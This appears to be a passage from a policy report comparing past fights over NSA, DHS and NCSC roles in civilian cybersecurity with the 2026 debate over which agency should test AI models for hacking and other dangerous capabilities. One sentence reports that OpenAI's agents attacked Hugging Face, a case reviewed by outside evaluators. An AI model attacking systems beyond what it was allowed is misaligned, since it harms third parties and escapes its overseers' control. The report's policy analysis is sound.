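The NCSC publishes advice for everyone from families to the operators of power stations, alerts about attacks, and yearly reviews of its own work. Its most relevant publications for AI concern Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. A centre in Oxfordshire examined Huawei's equipment before British networks used it, and a board under the NCSC's chief executive issued yearly public reports on the work. The 2019 report described serious defects in how Huawei wrote its software, but did not give attackers a guide to them. This undermines the argument that CAISI's assessments of models must stay secret.

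There is little good data on how companies regard the NCSC. In 2019 it promised not to pass details of an incident to Britain's data protection regulator without first seeking the victim's consent, so victims can ask it for help without bringing in a regulator. American companies had told GAO in 2005 that they feared DHS would pass their information to regulators. Government surveys usually find that few British businesses mention the NCSC when asked where they look for security advice. This suggests that many small firms don't know about it, but it doesn't show that they distrust it.

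The British arrangement answers the American objections unevenly:

- GCHQ is a civilian agency under the Foreign Secretary, so it avoids one of the "two strikes" that Dennis Blair said counted against the NSA, its military character.
- The NCSC has its own name, chief executive and London headquarters. A company dealing with it knows that it is talking to defenders, though they belong to the same organisation as the spies.
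- GCHQ published its process for disclosing software flaws in 2018. The process starts from a presumption of disclosure and gives the NCSC's leadership a senior role, but outsiders still can't check the individual decisions.
- The NCSC advises, and separate regulators enforce. Britain kept the power to punish companies away from its intelligence agency, as the United States did.

Beckstrom feared what would happen if a single organisation handled all government network monitoring. Britain's experience does not really show whether he was right, because individual departments and companies still monitor most of their own systems.

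Britain also put its AI Security Institute in the science and technology department instead of repeating the arrangement for AI. According to Transformer, the institute and CAISI have a formal agreement to share research and model testing. So the British example helps the case for an intelligence agency leading on civilian cybersecurity, but the same government chose a civilian lead for testing AI models and gave the intelligence agency a supporting role.

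### Is a White House coordinator enough?

The events of May 2026 support Frazier's point that the national cyber director is only as influential as the President lets him be. Trump pulled the draft order hours before he was due to sign it, without warning Cairncross or Bessent. Frazier proposes a clearer mandate in law.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls on Congress to go further, noting that only Congress can establish and fund an independent body to test AI models and perhaps license them.

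But a coordinator with the President's support can do a lot without legal authority, especially to stop something. According to Hindustan Times, Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to halt its public reports in June. He had no power to command CAISI, a Commerce Department centre, but it complied. Horizon Launchpad reports that his office led much of the drafting of the June order. Five months later he no longer held the job. A coordinator can have considerable power, but agencies can't plan on it lasting.

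A statute doesn't guarantee that an overseer stays effective either. CISA kept all its legal powers while it lost a third of its staff, and the sharing act lapsed twice because Congress couldn't agree on a renewal. The cyber director's office is also statutory. Legislation protects an agency's powers better than it protects its staff. The history supports having both a law and a President who wants to use it.

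Legislation is also slow. Thirty years passed between Reagan's directive and the law that let DHS issue compulsory directives, whereas the June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary scheme. Leicht accepts that a hurried bill would be worse, but he wants Congress to pass something modest on AI soon. He warns that laws written after a crisis often give more power to the executive, citing the PATRIOT Act of 2001. The creation of DHS illustrates another risk of such laws, since Congress designed the department in response to terrorism and cybersecurity was then a minor concern there for years.

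### Where the cases differ

The objection that did most to stop the NSA, that it would read Americans' messages, is much weaker when the job is testing a model. A tester gives the model a simulated network to attack and watches what it does, which doesn't involve any citizen's email. Hickok worries that developers trained these models on enormous amounts of personal data. A model can sometimes reproduce pieces of that data, but this gives an agency far less than live traffic would.

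Privacy becomes a concern again when the government wants to know how people are using a model. Uren describes a Google report on hackers who use relays and automated sign-ups to get anonymous access to the best models. To find them, developers would have to search customers' accounts and conversations. If developers passed those records to the government, the privacy arguments of 2012 would apply almost unchanged. An overseer could therefore have the NSA test models without giving it reports about users.

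The two cases also differ in who has the expertise. In 2009 even the NSA's opponents agreed that it had the best cybersecurity people in the government, and that was the main reason to put it in charge. No agency has a comparable lead in AI, because the people who know most about how frontier models work are at the companies that build them. The NSA's advantage is in judging whether a model's attack would succeed against a real target, which is a good reason to have it run some tests but a weaker reason to have it lead.

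Leicht thinks independent evaluators have the most expertise outside the developers. OpenAI used two of them, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how its agents came to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Leicht hopes such groups can become better at evaluations than the NSA, which could then no longer claim that only it can do the work. To outperform the NSA on hacking tests, they'd need access to classified information, and they'd still depend on developers for access to models.

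NIST adopted Dual_EC_DRBG because it relied on the NSA's advice about a kind of mathematics its own staff didn't understand well enough. An AI overseer is more likely to rely too much on AI companies than on an intelligence agency. In both cases, the remedy is to have enough capable staff to recognise bad advice, but such people are even more expensive to hire in AI.

AI also poses risks beyond hacking. Uren argues that the intelligence agencies should help assess models but shouldn't own the task, since no single agency has all the expertise required. The NSA, he notes, doesn't specialize in biological and chemical weapons. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists chemical and biological abilities alongside hacking in the work CAISI coordinates with other agencies. The June order covers only hacking, largely because Mythos made hacking the urgent problem. Horizon Launchpad notes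 that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects an equivalent of Mythos in biology soon, though many people doubt it.

The expertise needed to oversee AI can change from one model to the next, which did not happen in civilian cybersecurity. Attackers and their methods changed between 1984 and 2015, but experts in defending networks remained the obvious people to consult. If the next alarming AI model is good at designing biological viruses, the government will want virologists, and an agency chosen for its skill at hacking will have to look for them elsewhere. This favours a lead that can borrow experts from many agencies over one that is the best at a single subject. DHS's experience shows a risk of borrowing, though, because it had too few staff of its own to question the people on loan from the NSA.

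### What one case can prove

The NSA never ran civilian cybersecurity for long enough to show how many break-ins it would have stopped, or how much privacy people would have lost. It came closest from 1984 to 1987, when its director had formal authority over civilian standards, but Congress was already trying to take that authority away. The SolarWinds attack doesn't favour either agency, because DHS missed it and, as far as the public knows, so did the NSA.

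A single case can still disprove a general claim or show that something is possible. The DHS portal disproved the idea that the right recipient would get companies to share their data. If the suspicion about Dual_EC_DRBG is correct, an intelligence agency can get a weakness into a civilian standard through a civilian body acting in good faith, and one example is enough to justify precautions.

A single case is much weaker evidence about how often something happens. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that civilian lead agencies fail because they lack money and power. Suppose too that a record like DHS's would appear 90 percent of the time if this were true and 50 percent of the time if it weren't, because new agencies often struggle anyway. Learning about DHS should then raise that person's estimate to about 64 percent. The numbers are invented, but a change of this size is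 typical and leaves plenty of room for doubt.

Changes within the case are more informative because they hold more things constant. The 2015 directive is the best example, since the same agency gained one new power and the results improved. But OPM had discovered its second intruder only weeks earlier, and the agencies may have patched their computers because that frightened them.

The other way to do better is to compare many cases. RAND, a research organisation, studied how sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care enforce security standards. It identified four foundations for a regime that works: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, compliance checks, and means of enforcement. CAISI has the beginnings of leadership and institutional capacity but very little ability to enforce, so the RAND study is consistent with the lesson from DHS. But the study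 looked at regimes that enforce their standards, so it can't show whether a voluntary regime would have worked without enforcement.

The AI dispute involves the same NSA and Commerce Department as the cybersecurity dispute, and some of the same people have worked on both, which makes part of the history more useful as a guide. The NSA's habits of secrecy, its reputation abroad and NIST's lack of enforcement power were almost unchanged in 2026. The history is less useful on the technology, because nobody in 1987 or 2015 had to decide whether a company could release a product that might break into other companies' computers by itself.
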